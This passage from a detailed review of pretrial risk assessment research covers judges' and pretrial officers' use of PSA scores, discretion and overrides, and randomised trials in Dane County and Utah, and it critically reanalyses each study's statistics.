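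| Magistrate | Best tree, all decisions | New tree, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 78% | 84% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 77% |
| Judge 4 | 66% | 92% |
| Judge 16 | 83% | 92% |

No simple decision tree matched more than two-thirds of Judge 4's decisions on the full record. After the removal, Judge 4 looks like one of the most rule-bound magistrates in the county. The researchers also allowed the new trees to be more complex, so the removal does not account for the whole increase in matches.

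They defend the removal on the ground that no one can learn a magistrate's real rule from a wrong or incomplete record. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn which facts a magistrate usually weighs. But the percentages then describe only the remaining decisions. If a tree matches 85% of those and gets the removed ones wrong, it matches about 70% of the full caseload.

Raw accuracy is also a poor measure when one outcome is so common. A tree that always predicted refusal would match 82.5% of the decisions but would not help explain how magistrates choose. The paper therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on refusals and on personal bonds. Always predicting refusal scores only 50% on this measure, while Judge 4's new tree scores 93% and Judge 2's scores 75%, so the trees do pick up real patterns, at least in the decisions that the researchers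 kept.

### Similar defendants, same or different magistrate

To compare magistrates, the researchers took a case decided by one magistrate and found two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. They judged similarity by the recorded facts, giving more weight to important ones such as the type of offence and the defendant's age. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates.

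Similar cases had the same result about 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The 76% may be somewhat too high, since the paper reports rates of 60–70% for most individual magistrates and near 80% for some.

Manchanda and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the agreement they would expect from random guessing. That baseline is too low for a court that refuses most requests. Two unrelated cases drawn at random from the full set are both refusals 68% of the time and both personal bonds 3% of the time, so they agree 71% of the time. Agreement of 76% is only 5 percentage points higher.

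The 55% figure is odd in a different way, because magistrates should not agree less often on similar cases than on unrelated ones. This probably happened because the comparison gave every pair of magistrates equal weight, whatever their caseloads. Magistrates with fewer cases may have granted personal bonds more often, which would lower the agreement rate expected for unrelated cases. If the typical magistrate refused personal bonds to two-thirds of defendants, that rate would be about 55%. Similar facts would then have done almost nothing to make different magistrates agree.

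The 76% figure also has errors in opposite directions. It leaves out the unexplainable decisions, in which magistrates departed from their own usual pattern, which makes them look more consistent than they were. It can also make them look less consistent, because the two family assaults described above could count as similar cases, and a magistrate who treats them differently is not being inconsistent. Matched cases can also be years apart. A magistrate may have changed policy between 2020 and 2024, or reacted for a few weeks to a violent case, as judges in the mid-Atlantic city did.

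### Where two magistrates part ways

The researchers also looked for the kinds of defendant on whom particular magistrates disagree. No defendant had the same hearing before two magistrates, so the researchers used each magistrate's set of trees as a stand-in for that magistrate. They ran one magistrate's cases through both magistrates' sets and recorded the cases where the two sets' votes differed. They then used a search program to look for short combinations of facts that were common among those cases.

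For Judges 4 and 9, one such fact was that the defendant was 24 or younger. This was true in about 18% of the cases, and the two sets of trees disagreed on 94% of those cases. A 22-year-old like Cole could therefore expect opposite results from the two judges, although the published rule does not show which judge was harsher.

The paper reports that the 94% disagreement rate among these young defendants was 1.67 times the rate in the cases overall. This implies that the two sets disagreed on about 56% of all cases, so Judges 4 and 9 already differed widely. The search also covered 420 ordered pairs of magistrates and kept up to 150 candidate rules for each, so the published examples are among the most striking of a very large number.

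The magistrates also heard different mixes of cases, which complicates the comparison. The researchers trained a program to guess the magistrate from the facts of a case, and it was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random guessing among 21 people. Immigration holds, poverty and certain offences were noticeably more common before some magistrates than others, and many of the strongest disagreement rules involve those facts. Age was spread fairly evenly, so the rule about young defendants is more reliable than most.

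Because the caseloads differ, some of the gap between 76% and 55% may reflect unrecorded differences between defendants. A study with random assignment avoids this problem.

### Following the recommendation in Pittsburgh

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues studied judges who definitely had a tool's recommendation. The data came from 2017 to 2019 at Pittsburgh Municipal Court, where cases went to judges at random, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*. Large differences in judges' release rates must therefore come mainly from the judges themselves.

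When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The recommendation was therefore a better predictor of release with some judges than with others. Judges often departed from it because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did.

Anwar and colleagues also examined which judges follow the tool. The area a judge represents, the judge's age and their previous occupation all helped to predict how often they followed its recommendation. Half of the variation between judges was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about them. Some of this may reflect stable but unusual views of risk that have nothing to do with age or career, and some may be luck, particularly for judges with few cases. Because the figure describes differences between judges' averages,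 it does not mean that half of the decisions were random.

Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many people as those who followed it at a low rate, yet the reoffending rate did not differ between the defendants assigned to each group. Because this comparison covers all assigned defendants, not only those released, it avoids the selective labels problem, in which researchers see conduct on release only for the people a judge chose to let out. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often.

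From this, the RAND report concludes that if the judges who rarely follow the tool did so more often, the court could release more people and narrow racial gaps without harming public safety. Random assignment supports part of this argument by showing how defendants fare with one kind of judge instead of another, but judges were not randomly assigned to follow the tool. A judge who releases nearly everyone will follow nearly every release recommendation, even without reading it. This makes it hard to separate following the tool from being lenient, and the results may show that leniency was safe in Pittsburgh rather than that the tool's advice was good. A strict judge pushed into following the tool might also choose different release conditions from a judge who was already lenient.

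The study covers one court before the pandemic, and its rates may not apply to courts that use other tools. How often judges follow release recommendations depends partly on how often the tool makes them. New York City's tool recommended release on own recognizance in 88% of cases, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

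### How much of the spread lies between judges

The Pittsburgh figures allow a rough version of the variance split from the previous section if we assume that the judges who rarely followed release recommendations did so 25% of the time on average, the middle group 55% and the frequent followers 80%. These values fit the published bands and the threefold difference in releases. Among defendants whom the tool recommended for release, differences between judges would then account for about 11% of the variance in release, and variation within individual judges' caseloads would account for the other 89%. The within-judge share was similar in the mid-Atlantic city, at least about 85%.

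Much of the variation within a judge's caseload arises because defendants with the same recommendation can have very different records, as Cole and Dana do. The Harris County comparison removes some of this variation by matching defendants on their recorded facts, so the judge accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

The agreement rates can be turned into an estimate of that share. Similar cases had different results 24% of the time before the same magistrate, and 45% of the time before different magistrates. The extra 21 points come from changing the magistrate, and they are 47% of the 45. In terms of variance, this is the between-magistrate share among defendants with similar records. The estimate is sensitive to the problems described above:

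| Basis for the estimate | Agreement, same magistrate | Agreement, different magistrates | Share between magistrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 76% | 55% | 47% |
| Lower self-agreement, in line with most individual magistrates | 68% | 55% | 29% |
| Published averages, with unexplainable decisions put back | 61% | 52% | 18% |

The last row assumes that 18% of decisions were the opposite of what the magistrate usually decided on such facts, which is roughly what "unexplainable" means in the study. All three rows assume that the magistrates' cases were comparable. The less comparable they were, the lower the true share probably is.

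Differences between judges seem to explain about a tenth of the variation in release among defendants with the same recommendation, and may explain between a fifth and a half among defendants with similar records. The rest is variation among each judge's own decisions. The 100 hand-checked files suggest that a good part of it comes from facts that the judge knew but that were missing from the database. It is unknown how much is true inconsistency, because none of these judges decided the same file twice.

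## What judges and pretrial staff do with the score, and the reasons they give

Court records show how often judges depart from a recommendation but rarely why, so researchers have interviewed judges and watched them in court. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan also spoke to 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in the Midwestern court.

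The four courts used different risk tools, but judges in all of them said they relied on the score in some cases and set it aside in others. They cited their caseload, their view of the charge and the chance of public criticism as reasons.

### When judges lean on the score

Hearings usually lasted about five minutes, and one judge described getting the paperwork just as each case began. A judge the study calls Judge Brown normally looks for the facts behind a high score and decides whether they justify it. But Judge Brown also described rushing into court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the score. Judge Williams doubted some of the data behind the scores but still found very high and very low scores useful.

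This complicates Raji and Liu's model, in which every judge starts with a default decision. A judge who hasn't had time to read the file may have no default, and may then use the score as one.

Judges who knew more about a case compared the score with their own view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine. The score was high because of a long criminal record, but she rejected the strict conditions that pretrial staff recommended. She was just as ready to reject a low score if the defendant had a gun with an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual. Months later, in such a case, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was arguing for release based on a low score. She ordered detention, citing the weapon.

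Judge Miller advised trusting the tool over gut feeling when the judge is going to release the defendant anyway, and departing from it when something about the case doesn't match. Taken literally, this means following the tool when its result matches the judge's own view.

Concern about publicity also influenced judges, especially in the South and West, where they stood for re-election. Judges in the Southern court talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that could put them in the next day's edition. A released defendant who hurts someone makes the news, while a low-risk defendant who stays in jail rarely does.

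A score can give a judge some protection from criticism. Judge Hall admitted citing it to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant detained. This protection may also explain how Kentucky judges responded to lenient recommendations. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge opened by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score conflicted with their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

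Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to legitimise punitive orders. The interviews are better evidence of selective use than of a punitive purpose. Judge Hall used a score to defend a lenient order, and Judge Garcia overrode a high score in the drug case because she thought it too harsh. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure how these habits affect release. Judges' incentives still favour harshness, because they face no political consequences for being stricter than the score.

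### Confirming a decision already made

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges who used the PSA in three cities that adopted it early, with populations of about 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000. The article does not give the number of judges. Its title refers to a theory by the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who hold that judges, like everyone else, mostly decide by fast intuition and should check it with slower, deliberate reasoning. A risk score could prompt that check, for example by leading a judge whose hunch is to detain to reconsider after seeing a low score.

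DeMichele and colleagues used the theory as a framework without testing it, and the judges they interviewed often described something closer to the reverse. Even judges who liked the PSA tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached, and thought it more useful for less experienced colleagues. When the score conflicted with their judgement, they described checking the score against their own sense of the case. One judge who was enthusiastic about the tool would still override it if the defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge.

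All the judges found some value in the PSA, but they gave fairly specific reasons for departing from it. In domestic violence cases, several wanted police reports, the victim's statement and an assessment of how likely the violence was to turn deadly, none of which the PSA uses. Another judge thought the PSA was too harsh on people whom police repeatedly arrest for being a public nuisance. These people score as very high risk because they miss many court dates, and this judge was inclined to override the recommendation against release.

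Some judges said the tool challenged their intuition. One found it hard to accept releasing someone charged with a serious burglary when data from a million cases suggested the person was unlikely to commit another. Judges who had used an older tool found it disorienting that the PSA left out factors they had learned to associate with risk.

One judge guessed, without data, that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. Many overrides are based on the same belief that a judge who adds personal knowledge to the score will decide better than the judge or the tool would alone.

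Esthappan cites an earlier national survey, by the same research group, that asked judges how they used pretrial tools. About 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% often decide in line with a tool that they do not often agree with. Some may be deferring to the tool against their own judgement, while others may disagree with the score but reach the recommended decision for a different reason.

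### A tool that judges ignored

A judge can also exercise discretion by never looking at the score. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) is a study of this in Pennsylvania, where courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. The instrument is used after conviction and predicts whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission, which built the tool.

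Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Pruss discloses having campaigned against this kind of technology, but the commission's own analysis also found no change in the decisions the tool was meant to influence.

The tool's design is part of the explanation. It gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points, but after years of public criticism the commission stopped showing judges the risk score. The form now reads "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for those in between, so a judge can't tell from the label whether the risk is low or high. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report, which might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to the usual sentence.

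Some of the judges ordered these reports after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's advice.

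Many judges also knew little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another judge was attending an online training session in the background during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

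Distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others worried about racial bias or thought experienced judges did not need the help. Yet most favoured using data, and a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Nine judges said that judges dislike being told what to do, but each said this did not apply to them.

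All of this implies that *J*, the model's probability that a judge follows a conflicting recommendation, is about zero. *J* is the same for a judge who studies the recommendation and rejects it as for one who has never found it on the form. Better training, however, might help the second judge but would probably do little for the first.

The PSA is harder to overlook because it comes with a recommendation about the decision the judge is about to make, and in many courts someone reads it aloud. Pruss's findings therefore should not be used to estimate how often bail judges ignore their tools. Even so, few of the Dane County judges who reviewed bail orders looked at the PSA printout.

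### Before the file reaches the judge

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) found that pretrial officers, who prepare the scores, have a good deal of discretion, as judges do. Riley interviewed 74 people, 26 in 11 states and the other 48 in Virginia. Most of the Virginia interviewees were pretrial officers or supervisors, and 16 were public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings.

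Virginia's tool, unlike the PSA, depends partly on an interview with the defendant in jail. One question is whether the defendant has a job. One officer told Riley that working 20 hours a week counted as having a job, whether or not the defendant paid tax on the earnings. Another officer in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state manual's definition of past drug abuse was also loose enough for officers to apply their own standards.

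Suppose two defendants with otherwise identical files each work 25 hours a week, and a different officer interviews each of them. One officer counts the first defendant as employed, but the other doesn't count the second as employed, so the second gets a worse score. If the difference changes the recommendation, the judge may release the first defendant and jail the second while following the recommendation both times. The court's records would show different inputs and no overrides. The calculation is still deterministic, but its result depends on which officer conducted the interview.

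Some officers deliberately change answers. One described going back to the employment and drug questions when a defendant was close to the cutoff for a release recommendation, to see whether a different answer would change the result. It usually didn't, and when it did, the officer only sometimes gave the defendant the better result.

| What the officer does | What the judge can see |
|---|---|
| Interprets a vague question strictly or generously | The answer, but not the standard behind it |
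| Changes an answer to get a different recommendation | Only the final answer |
| Formally overrides the recommendation | The override and a written reason |
| Leaves the recommendation alone but describes aggravating or mitigating facts | The description |

Virginia tells pretrial officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. The written descriptions do not count towards that limit, so officers can use them to avoid it. Some officers never override a recommendation, because they believe the tool works best when staff leave it alone. Another overrode recommendations so often that the state questioned him about it.

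The officers' reasons resemble the judges'. One overrode release recommendations for homeless heroin users who she feared would die of an overdose, a danger the tool does not measure. Others worried about blame. One officer always recommended against bond for defendants charged with rape, overriding the score when necessary, and explained that if the judge then released the person, the judge would be responsible. Esthappan's judges also sometimes deflected blame, but they did so by citing the score.

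Jail staff can also affect the result. Pretrial officers suspected that guards who didn't want to arrange an interview sometimes reported that the defendant had refused it. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the defendant.

The PSA needs no interview, which removes some of these opportunities. But a pretrial manager in another state told Riley that counties there interpreted PSA factors differently, and someone still has to decide which local offences count as violent. Kentucky calculates PSA scores centrally, but its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, which give them another way to influence the judge.

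Riley's interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Researchers could count formal overrides, which are recorded, but they would find no record of a generous reading of "employed". In the mid-Atlantic city, judges were much less likely to release defendants when an officer had advised overriding the algorithm, so the officers' choices may matter a good deal.

### The months before an election

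If fear of criticism affects how judges use scores, their behaviour should change when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this using bail decisions made around a competitive partisan election. Its online appendix describes 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges faced re-election in 2017. For each quarter before and after the vote, the researchers compared how these judges' decisions changed with how the other 38 judges' decisions changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in crime.

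The two groups of judges had similar cases. In each group, the algorithm recommended detention for 20% of defendants, and 43% of defendants faced a felony charge. Over the whole period, each group released about two-thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

Just before the election, the judges who faced voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. A defendant with a detention recommendation therefore had a chance of release that depended partly on when the judge decided the case. The change must have come from the judges' circumstances rather than from the algorithm.

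This does not necessarily mean that the judges trusted the algorithm more. Fear of bad publicity could make judges stricter and raise agreement with detention recommendations, just as leniency alone could explain agreement with release recommendations in Pittsburgh. In the model, stricter judges would have a lower release threshold, *τ*, with no change in *J*. Comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff could help separate the two explanations.

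Angelova and colleagues also found little change in pretrial misconduct, and concluded that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result is limited evidence for that conclusion, because a real effect could be too small to detect. Defendants with a detention recommendation make up a fifth of all defendants, so if their release rate fell by 10 percentage points, judges would detain an extra 2% of all defendants. If 40% of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The judges facing re-election heard fewer than 900 cases in an average quarter, and with that many cases, chance alone would typically move the rate by more than 0.8 points.

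The election result fits what judges told Esthappan about newspapers and voters. It also fits the fall in releases after a violent crime by someone on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the judges whose overrides were least accurate overreacted most to such crimes.

### Do judges defer too much or too little?

Critics of risk scores worry about over-reliance, in which judges accept a recommendation they would have rejected if they had thought about the case. They also worry about disuse, in which judges give the score no weight even when it could have corrected a mistake. A high rate of agreement between judges and scores does not rule out disuse, because judges would often have made the same decision without the score.

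Judges in New York City show little sign of over-relying on release recommendations in serious cases. They imposed bail in 41% of the violent felony cases in which the city's tool recommended release, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn were the most likely to follow the tool, and those on Staten Island the least.

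The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) explains that New York law tells judges to decide according to what will bring the defendant back to court, but also lists factors they must consider, some of which the tool leaves out. A judge may depart from the recommendation because of those factors, so these departures do not prove that judges ignored the tool. Still, 90% of people released after the tool recommended release on recognizance attended every court date, so the recommendation deserves some weight.

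Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, detained or electronically monitored 80.4% of people with low risk scores in the hearings that volunteers and advocates followed, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Community Court-Watching Report Details Second Year of Pretrial Fairness Act Implementation*. The coalition campaigns for pretrial release. Its figure may also overstate how often judges detain or monitor low-score defendants in general, because prosecutors are more likely to seek detention when the charge is serious.

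The evidence that judges disregard the score is stronger than the evidence that they rely on it too much, at least when the score recommends release in a serious case. Over-reliance seems to occur in particular circumstances, such as a crowded afternoon when the judge has read only the number. A judge is also least likely to notice a wrong input then. If an officer has adjusted the answers used to calculate the score, a judge who defers to it is relying on the officer's judgment.

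### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good at uncovering causes that court data don't record, such as a judge being unable to find the recommendation on the form, or two officers in one agency disagreeing about what counts as a job. But interviews are poor at showing how common such things are. Court administrators helped Esthappan recruit judges, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Pruss points out that those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their neglect of this one more striking.

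Judges may also not know why they decided a case one way or the other, particularly after dozens of short hearings. *Some Observations: Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA* reports that before Illinois changed its bail law in 2023 through the Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA), judges in four counties gave no reason for between 49% and 88% of their bond decisions. Under the new law, unexplained decisions became rare, and observers saw none where detention was at issue. A reason given in court is better evidence than one recalled in an interview months later, but a judge can still choose it after deciding.

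The same problem affects what judges say about the score. A judge who cites a low score when releasing someone may have relied on it, or may have already decided and used the score to justify the decision. Even then, the judge may sincerely believe that the score influenced the decision. To learn whether the score changed the order, researchers need to compare similar cases in which judges did and did not see it, preferably with the cases that include a score chosen at random.

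## Two randomised trials of showing judges the score

The Access to Justice Lab has run trials of this kind with courts in several American states. Software or court staff calculate the PSA for every eligible defendant, the judge receives it in randomly chosen cases, and the judge then decides each case as usual. In Dane County, a clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. The commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender all got the printout if the number was even, and none of them did if it was odd. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into one group. In Utah, the lab randomised by defendant, so a person arrested more than once was in the same group each time.

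Random assignment should give the two groups nearly the same mix of defendants, so any difference in judges' orders too large to be chance must come from the printout. The researchers also know what the tool recommended in the cases where the judge never saw it, so they can measure how often judges agree with the tool without its help, which ordinary court records cannot show.

These trials measure the effect of showing judges a score, not the effect of following it. Neither trial used the table to set any group's orders, so conclusions about a binding rule need extra assumptions. The Dane County trial also does not measure the effect of the county's other reforms in those years, such as faster hearings and text-message reminders, because defendants in both groups got them.

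### Dane County: small shifts in both directions

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's early data. The counts below come from their two tables, one for each group.

| Printout | Recommendation | Signature bond ordered | Cash bail ordered | Share given cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | Signature bond | 510 | 89 | 15% |
| Not shown | Cash bail | 195 | 149 | 43% |
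| Shown | Signature bond | 543 | 70 | 11% |
| Shown | Cash bail | 162 | 173 | 52% |

Judges' decisions agreed with the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The printout made orders stricter for some defendants and milder for others, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25% without the printout and 26% with it.

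The table also gives an estimate of *J*, the probability in Raji and Liu's model that a judge gives way to a conflicting recommendation. Without the printout, 57% of the defendants recommended for cash bail got a signature bond. Showing judges the printout moved about 8 of those 57 percentage points to cash bail, so *J* is about 0.15, close to the 0.14 from the cutoff in the mid-Atlantic city. For signature bond recommendations the same calculation gives 0.23, but it depends on so few cases that *J* may be the same for both recommendations.

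The shift was small, but it made bail orders noticeably easier to predict from the recommendation. The recommendation accounted for 10% of the variance in orders when nobody at the hearing could see it, and 19% when they could. Greiner and colleagues likewise found, in the first year of data, that bail types and amounts varied less in the group with the printout, a difference they described as strong.

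Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the overwhelming majority of these hearings. The standard error accounts for chance in which cases fell into which group, but not for differences between commissioners. Judges in Pittsburgh followed their tool at very different rates, so another commissioner in Hanson's county might have responded quite differently.

Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he started with the failure-to-appear score and the missed court dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also paid little attention to the recommendation, because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. Agreement may therefore have risen mostly because Hanson was reading the scores and the record. He called the PSA the best tool he had, and near the end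 of the trial he told a researcher that he would be astonished if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

### Were the decisions more accurate?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count an order as correct if it gives a signature bond to someone who would not commit misconduct on one, or cash bail to someone who would. A signature bond followed by misconduct is a false negative. Cash bail for someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond is a false positive, which nobody can observe directly because the court never gave that person a signature bond.

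Randomisation lets researchers estimate the change in false positives without knowing how many there are. The share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these defendants in one group, fewer of them get unnecessary cash bail there.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published in the first analysis of these cases allow a rough estimate of the change in the error rate. Without the printout, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest. With it, 53.1% did, so false positives fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The overall error rate was 1.7 points lower with the printout, but the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the defendants'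 characteristics, found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests.

A detectable change in the commissioner's accuracy would have been surprising. If the printout only ever moved orders towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of them. If 60% of those changes corrected an error and 40% introduced one, the error rate would fall by about one point, which a trial of this size would probably miss. The null result rules out a large improvement in accuracy, but not a small improvement or a small loss.

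The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants' conduct only through the bail order, which is doubtful in Dane County. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud in front of the defendant. When the commissioner did not specify a level of supervision, the county's pretrial office used the recommended level in cases with a printout and its own judgement in the rest. Some defendants with identical bail orders may therefore have been supervised differently because of the trial.

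### The score, or a language model, without the judge

The PSA alone never set a defendant's bail in the trial, so its accuracy has to be estimated from cases the commissioner decided. When the table recommended a signature bond and the commissioner ordered cash bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the best and worst possibilities for these defendants to calculate a range for the PSA's error rate relative to the commissioner's. There were few such cases, so the range is narrow enough to be useful.

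The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail orders) than the commissioner, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how much an unnecessary order matters compared with a missed court date or a new violent arrest. The results favour the commissioner if an unnecessary order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date, or at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent arrest. Below those values the results are inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

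This comparison strongly favours lenient decisions. Only about 6% of the defendants had a new violent arrest, so when that is the outcome measured, nearly every cash bail order counts as an error. A rule that gave everyone a signature bond would probably do better than both the commissioner and the PSA. The table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner ordered it in 25%, and this gap explains much of the PSA's poor result. A more lenient table using the same scores might have done better.

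The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, in the commissioner's place. They gave it each defendant's PSA inputs, told it to act as a Dane County judge weighing unnecessary jail against the three risks, and asked it to choose release or cash bail. Its decisions were also harsher than the commissioner's, with substantially more false positives and a higher overall error rate. Llama 3 is much weaker than today's models, and it wasn't given the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said. The researchers used only one prompt, and different wording about the harm of jail might have produced milder decisions.

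Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the best rule for when to show judges the printout. They found it was best to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, but even this would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### The final results from Madison

The early analysis used around 40% of the trial's cases. The final report covers all of them, with two years of follow-up. Its summary, by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, gives the orders for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, which is Cole's score:

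| Printout | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |

A defendant like Cole was thus less likely to get a signature bond if the case number was even. The order was no easier to predict, though, because 45% is about as close to 50% as 58% is. Nearly all of the extra cash bail was in the lowest band, so the score mostly led to small sums rather than sums chosen to keep someone in jail.

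Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in new arrests, which followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. They also found no significant difference in new violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They conclude that the PSA neither brought the benefits the county hoped for nor did any harm.

They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA ranked defendants poorly in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates differed surprisingly little between low and high scorers. That comparison leaves out people who were never released, so it may understate the PSA's accuracy if the commissioner kept the riskiest high scorers in jail.

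The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on defendants' conduct. Only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with bail set, according to an estimate made with a recent statistical method. If the printout changed 6% of orders and bail would deter 5% of the people affected, the printout would change the conduct of about 3 defendants in every 1,000, even if every change were towards stricter bail. On those numbers, even a much more accurate score would have made no visible difference unless it changed far more orders.

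### Utah: judges harsher than the tool

The Utah trial took place in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties, where judges decided from files on a screen. It left out defendants with records from other states that Utah's software could not read. Imai and colleagues report 9,855 first arrests, and in each group they give the combinations of recommendation and order as shares of all cases. Cash bail despite a recommendation of release on own recognizance made up 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Dividing by the number of defendants who got each recommendation gives the rates that matter to a defendant:

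| Recommendation | Given cash bail, PSA not shown | Given cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on own recognizance | 80% | 72% |
| Anything else | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 82% | 76% |

Without the PSA, judges set cash bail for four out of five defendants whom the tool would have recommended releasing, nearly the same rate as for other defendants. When judges were given the PSA, they released 28% of the defendants it recommended releasing, compared with 20% without it. The group with the PSA happened to have slightly fewer release recommendations (64% against 66%), so a chance difference in recommendations cannot explain why it had more releases.

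In Utah, judges' agreement with the tool rose from 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. But only the recommendations to release had a measurable effect. Judges accepted about one in ten of the release recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, while the change among the other defendants was small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the few defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice had unusually strong cases for release. Another is that a recommendation other than simple release was not necessarily advice to set cash bail.

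The two courts' tables were about equally strict. The tool recommended something other than simple release for 36% of defendants in Dane County and 35% in Utah. But without the PSA, judges set cash bail in 25% of Dane County cases and 82% of Utah cases. Similar advice therefore left the use of cash bail unchanged in one place and cut it by 5 points in the other. The defendants also differed, partly because Dane County police gave many people suspected of lesser offences a citation instead of arresting them, so the judges' strictness may not explain the whole difference.

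In Utah, showing judges the PSA made orders less predictable among defendants with the same recommendation. When the PSA recommended release, the chance of cash bail was 80% if the judge didn't see it and 72% if the judge did. The recommendation explained more of the variance in orders when judges saw it, about 2% rather than 0.4%, but the variance among defendants with the same recommendation also grew by nearly a fifth. When almost all judges do one thing and the tool suggests another, following it occasionally makes outcomes less certain. Outcomes would become more certain only if judges followed it most of the time.

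Imai and colleagues count new arrests over two years. From their figures, 16.2% of defendants without the PSA and 17.1% of those with it were arrested again, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy calculation from Dane County can also be applied here, where it shows an improvement. Unnecessary cash bail fell by about 4.5 percentage points and releases followed by a new arrest rose by about 0.8, so the error rate fell by 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.9.

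Most defendants are not arrested again, so in a court that sets cash bail for 82% of them, almost any shift towards release will reduce errors. The reduction in errors therefore does not show that the PSA helped Utah judges identify which defendants would be arrested again. The shift avoided about five unnecessary bail orders for each extra release that ended in a new arrest. Someone who thinks such a release is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary bail order would prefer that judges decide without the PSA.

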